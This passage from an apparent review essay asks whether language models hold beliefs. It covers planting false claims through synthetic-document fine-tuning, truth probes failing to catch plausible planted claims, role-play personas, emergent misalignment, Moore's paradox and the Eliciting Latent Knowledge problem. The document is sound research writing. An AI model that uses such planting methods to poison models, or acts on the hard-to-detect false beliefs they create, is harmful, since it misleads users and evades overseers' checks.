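- **Synthetic documents:** they had a language model write 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other texts from a world in which the claim was true, and fine-tuned on these together with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

They then tested how deeply the model held each claim. One claim was that cakes bake best at 450°F, although the usual temperature is 350°F.

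**Generality** means the model uses the claim where it's relevant, even if nobody mentions it. The researchers asked models for smart oven software, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and a rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance costs, which depend on how hot its ovens run. Models given a prompt or synthetic documents mostly responded as if the claim were true, but directly edited models did not. This agrees with Niu and colleagues' finding that an edit about toothache didn't carry over to "tooth pain".

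To test **robustness**, the researchers told the model that it had just learned a false claim and should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the mistake in a text that stated the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often gave the claim up. Models trained on synthetic documents usually kept it, and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. Longer reasoning made little difference. In one case, the model mentioned that 350°F is the common advice and still settled on 450°F.

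The most absurd claims were less stable. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but could also identify it as false when asked to criticise a text, so whether it treated the law as true depended on the task.

The third test was **internal similarity** to ordinary beliefs. A standard truth probe classified most of the planted claims as true and the real facts as false, whether the claims were planted with synthetic documents or by prompting. But prompted models often abandoned their claims under pressure, so passing this test doesn't guarantee a stable belief. In a prompted model, the probe may detect what is true according to the prompt.

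Slocum and colleagues therefore also used a stricter probe. They planted 20 true and 20 false claims in a smaller model and trained probes specifically to tell the false ones from true statements, testing each probe on a claim left out of its training. The probes caught most of the false claims, but not the most plausible ones planted through synthetic documents. The missed claims included all the invented news from after the model's original training data ended and three of five false claims about earlier events.

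Even when a probe can distinguish a planted claim from other claims, the model may still believe it. The synthetic documents used to plant the claim contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have detected that difference. People can likewise remember that a fact surprised them without doubting it.

On the dispositional account, the model trained on documents about cakes believes that cakes bake best at 450°F. It doesn't know this, because the claim is false. Ordinary training produces a model's true beliefs in much the same way, from documents that agree with each other, so the experiment also raises the question of whether those beliefs count as knowledge. For a reliabilist, that depends on how reliable the documents are, just as whether a person knows something they were told depends on how reliable the source is.

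### Playing a part

A persona can make a model assert falsehoods without any of this. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters from the past, ten of them real people. For each character they wrote 120 false statements that the character would have believed, such as Darwin's likely belief that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. They placed truth-probe readings on a scale where the average false statement is 0 and the average true one is 1. They also challenged the model after each claim ("Are you sure? Many experts disagree.") and asked questions whose answers depended on that claim.

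The table compares three kinds of training. In the first, the model learned from 300 answers written in character. In the second, called Open Character Training, it learned to prefer such answers to its own and then to describe itself as the character. In the third, it learned from bad medical advice, which produces "emergent misalignment", where narrow training makes a model malicious in general.

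| Training | Shift towards "true" | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After the first kind of training, the model almost always identified itself as the character but rarely stood by the character's false beliefs. It defended the character's true claims 65% of the time, so giving in to pressure doesn't fully explain why it dropped the false ones. It often withdrew a false claim while staying in character. The simplest reading is that it asserted the false claims without believing them. Results were similar for characters created by a prompt alone.

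The third row isn't strictly comparable with the others, because its probe figure is for statements that deny or endorse historical atrocities, while its other figures cover a wider range of false statements. The training also changed the direction that best separates true from false, so Sturgeon and colleagues had to train a new probe for each model. They acknowledge that their probes may track how likely or coherent a statement is. Still, the behavioural and probe results both suggest that some training changes more than the role a model plays.

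Slocum and colleagues did find that a prompt could reverse a truth probe's output, but their prompts tried to convince the model that something was true, whereas these prompts told it who to be. An actor can say the same words as a misinformed person without believing them.

### Moore's paradox

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", although both parts could be true at once. The usual explanation is that someone who asserts something presents herself as believing it. The absurdity disappears if she is only reading the words aloud, and a model playing a role is more like someone reading aloud than someone speaking for herself.

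In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether 12 models understand this requirement. The models judged whether sentences spoken by someone called Robin made sense. Like people, they accepted Moore's kind of sentence less often than ordinary ones but more often than outright contradictions. When Robin was reading the first part of such a sentence from a worksheet, the models accepted it 40 percentage points more often on average, or 53 points when they could reason first. Acceptance of ordinary sentences rose much less.

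The models seem to reach these judgements without thinking through what Robin believes. In one case, she has good evidence that a glass walkway is safe but can't bring herself to believe it. When asked what she might say, most models ruled out "The walkway is safe, but I don't believe that it is." But when told that she *had* said such a sentence, they accepted that situation as a likely explanation. The options also included situations in which Robin wasn't asserting anything, such as reading aloud. A listener consistent with the model's own view of speakers would have chosen only from those, even if an odd sentence forces a listener to guess at some reason for it. Some models named Moore in more than 89% of their written reasoning, so they may mainly be applying a rule they have read about.

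So these models have the ability to judge such sentences, and apparently some information about the paradox. But every sentence they judged was Robin's, so we can't tell whether they believe what they themselves assert. Asking a model directly wouldn't settle it either, because "I believe that it is raining" is also a sentence the model writes, and a model playing a role can write it for the character.

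### What the model knows or what a person would say

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu stated the general problem behind these cases in a 2021 report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They imagined an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. In some sequences of actions, a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted footage looks fine to a person, but the system's internal states may contain the information that the diamond is gone. The problem is to train a "reporter", a program that reads those states and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

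The obvious method is to train the reporter on cases in which people can check the answer. However, at least two reporters would do equally well:

- The **direct translator** finds out what the system itself represents about the diamond and reports that.
- The **human simulator** works out what a person watching the video would conclude and reports that.

The translator and the human simulator give the same answers whenever people are right. They differ only when the video fools people, which is when we need the reporter most. If people mislabel even a few training cases because they were fooled, the human simulator fits the labels better than the translator does. Christiano and colleagues considered many ways of favouring the translator, such as rewarding reporters that give consistent answers or need less computation. For each, they could describe a situation in which it might still produce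 a simulator.

Truth probes are simple reporters, and a probe for "true and easy to check online" is close to a human simulator. Contrast-consistent search drops the labels and looks for consistent answers instead, but a human simulator's answers are also consistent, since a person who thinks the diamond is in the vault will deny that it's missing. The experiments on hidden knowledge and on the model that always says yes don't cover the hardest case, where nobody knows the right answers, because the researchers already had those answers and could check the probes against them.

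Planted claims allow a more direct test. If researchers have trained a model to believe that cakes bake best at 450°F, a direct translator should report 450°F and a human simulator 350°F. The researchers know both answers in advance, so they could train a reporter on ordinary facts and then check which answer it gives. Even a reporter that answers 450°F might fail on the vault, because an oven temperature is simpler to report than a situation that no person understands.
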